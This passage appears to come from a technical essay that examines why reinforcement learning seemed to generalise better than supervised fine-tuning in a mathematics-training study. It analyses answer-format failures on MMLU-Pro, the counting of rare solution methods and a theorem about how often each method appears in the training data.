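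RL also selects its problems in a way that ordinary SFT does not. The method used by Hou and colleagues compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. During RL, the model therefore learns mainly from problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in vision-language models to this selection, and proposes filtering SFT data to reduce the gap. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that when they removed the problems the model had never solved during RL, SFT generalised better from the remaining 10,000 or so solutions than from the original 15,000.

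### How much of the gap is answer format

Some individual scores are too low to reflect knowledge or reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing would give about 10% or more. The original model scored 9.2, and the model trained on one Qwen3 14B solution per problem scored 1.1. The trained model probably failed to give most of its answers in a form the scoring program could read. The scores on MMLU-Pro+, a related test, are similarly low.

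The last column averages the ten general benchmarks other than these two tests. All the SFT models in the table trained on one solution per problem.

| Model | All 12 benchmarks | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 9.2 | 21.0 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3 14B | 34.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model | 38.7 | 19.4 | 13.8 | 43.2 |
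| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3 14B | 40.1 | 21.3 | 15.1 | 44.5 |

Excluding the two tests shrinks the gap between RL and SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions from 5.1 points to 1.6, and the gap between RL and SFT on Qwen3 14B's solutions from 8.9 to 3.0. The model trained on the 70/30 mixture with only one solution per problem comes within 0.3 points of RL, so SFT hardly needed the larger dataset on these ten benchmarks.

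Format could also explain much of the improvement from that larger dataset. Training on 138,000 of the RL-trained model's solutions instead of 15,000 raised the average by 5.0 points. Matching RL's scores on just MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ would have raised it by 3.7 points. Hou and colleagues give only the average for the larger datasets and do not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so this explanation is possible but not established.

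SFT on mathematics does not always lower MMLU-Pro scores. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B this way, its score rose from 61.8% to 74.4%. They used different models and longer training, but their result makes it less likely that the very low scores are an unavoidable effect of SFT.

A model that can't adapt to a new answer format has failed to generalise, but this is weak evidence that it lacks a solution method. The failure in Sokoban was similar, since the model solved the puzzle but answered in the wrong words.

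### Counting the rare methods

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more examples of rare methods. They had Qwen3 32B label the methods in each solution and merged the labels into 138 categories. They count a method as covered if it appears at least 100 times in a dataset, and as rare if it is in the bottom 20% by frequency. The dataset with one solution per problem covered 101 methods, the dataset with eight per problem covered 132, and the attempts made during RL covered 137.

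A fixed threshold of 100 makes coverage rise with the size of the dataset even if the mix of methods stays the same. A method used in 0.2% of solutions would appear about 30 times in 15,000 solutions and about 276 times in 138,000, so it would become "covered" only because the dataset had grown. Comparing 101 covered methods with 132 therefore cannot separate the effect of rare methods from the effect of having more solutions.

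The categories also mix methods, such as "proof by contradiction" and "case analysis", with topics, such as "prime numbers" and "statistics". All of "logical deduction" is one category, so the count cannot show whether a model was trained on enough examples of modus tollens. Hou and colleagues manually checked some of the judgements about incorrect solutions, but report no similar check of the method labels.

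The paper's strongest evidence comes from an experiment that removed rare methods. It compared an SFT model trained on extra generated solutions, filtered to keep only common methods, with one trained on the full range.

| Answers using a rare method | Rare methods removed | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, all answers | 455 | 550 |
| MMLU-Pro, correct answers | 40 | 108 |
| MMLU-Pro+, all answers | 431 | 589 |
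| MMLU-Pro+, correct answers | 21 | 84 |

The model trained without these examples still used rare methods fairly often, but far fewer of those answers were correct. This fits the idea that examples of a method help a model apply it properly. It is weaker evidence that rare methods improve general reasoning, because Hou and colleagues do not report how the benchmark scores changed. Removing the solutions may have removed many of the problems that call for those methods. Differences in format could also explain part of the result, because the scoring program can mark an answer correct only if it can parse the answer.

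### What the theorem shows

Hou and colleagues also prove a result about a single-layer transformer. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer goes with a cue in the question that points to one solution method. The training questions contain the cues for all K methods. In the SFT data, one method is common for each question and the others are rare. Each test question contains only one cue, so only the matching method works.

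For a method with share p of the SFT solutions to a question, the theorem gives these limits when K is large:

- If p is at least 1/log K, the SFT model's error is at most a constant times 1/K³.
- If p is at most 1/K, the SFT model gives the correct answer with probability at most one half.

For 100 methods, the first limit is about 22% and the second is 1%, ignoring constants. The theorem does not cover the range between them. The RL model's reward is the total probability of all the correct answers, so no method counts for more than another and the model learns them equally. Its error is therefore at most a constant times 1/K³ for every method.

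The theorem concerns a method's share of the data, not the number of examples. Adding ten times as many solutions in the same proportions leaves the expected share unchanged. Having more solutions for each problem does make a rare method more likely to appear at least once among them. But the theorem is a better explanation of why a more balanced dataset should help than of why a larger one should.

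It also makes the task easy for RL, because the model already has the correct link between every cue and its answer and only has to learn which cues to attend to. The proof uses the exact average reward over all possible attempts, so RL can't miss a rare method by chance. In practice, RL samples a limited number of attempts. If a model uses a method in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts uses it is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. If the model never uses the method, RL has no successful use of it to reward.

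SFT can teach such a method directly, and it may help if the training data explain when the method applies as well as showing it in use. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, found that models tend to apply Pythagoras's theorem when a question mentions a "right angle", even if the triangle has none. They rewrote mathematical training data as theorems with explicit conditions and counterexamples. SFT on these raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a mathematics test from 30.6% to 39.4%, while SFT on ordinary solutions lowered it to 23.4%. The ordinary solutions may have been a weak comparison, since Ren and colleagues also found that training on short solutions can do harm. Still, the result suggests that how the data present a method can matter as well as how often the method appears.

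### Overfitting, coverage and the remaining difference

Overfitting explains little of the gap between SFT and RL that Hou and colleagues found on general benchmarks. The two methods led to similar scores on new mathematics problems, and the models differed mainly on other kinds of tasks. *Logic-RL* provides the clearest sign of extra memorisation under SFT, but the SFT and RL models it compared also learned from different solutions.

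Missing variety explains much more of the failure in the card game. When Lin and colleagues varied the rule, SFT accuracy with face cards worth 5 rose from zero to 64%. Adding worked solutions then helped with numbers left out of training. Poor coverage had led to a shortcut, because the model could ignore a rule that never changed in the training data. But coverage of the problems cannot fully explain why SFT and RL differed in the original experiment, because Chu and colleagues trained both on the same rule. RL also gave the model feedback, retries and solutions of its own, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

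In the comparison by Hou and colleagues, two benchmarks with suspiciously low scores account for about 3.7 points of the 5.1-point gap between RL and SFT trained on the RL-trained model's solutions. At most the remaining 1.4 points, spread over ten benchmarks, are clearly unaffected by those low scores, and rare methods may explain some of them. A better test would keep the number of solutions fixed, vary the share that use one rare method, and measure accuracy on problems that require it, counting unreadable answers separately.
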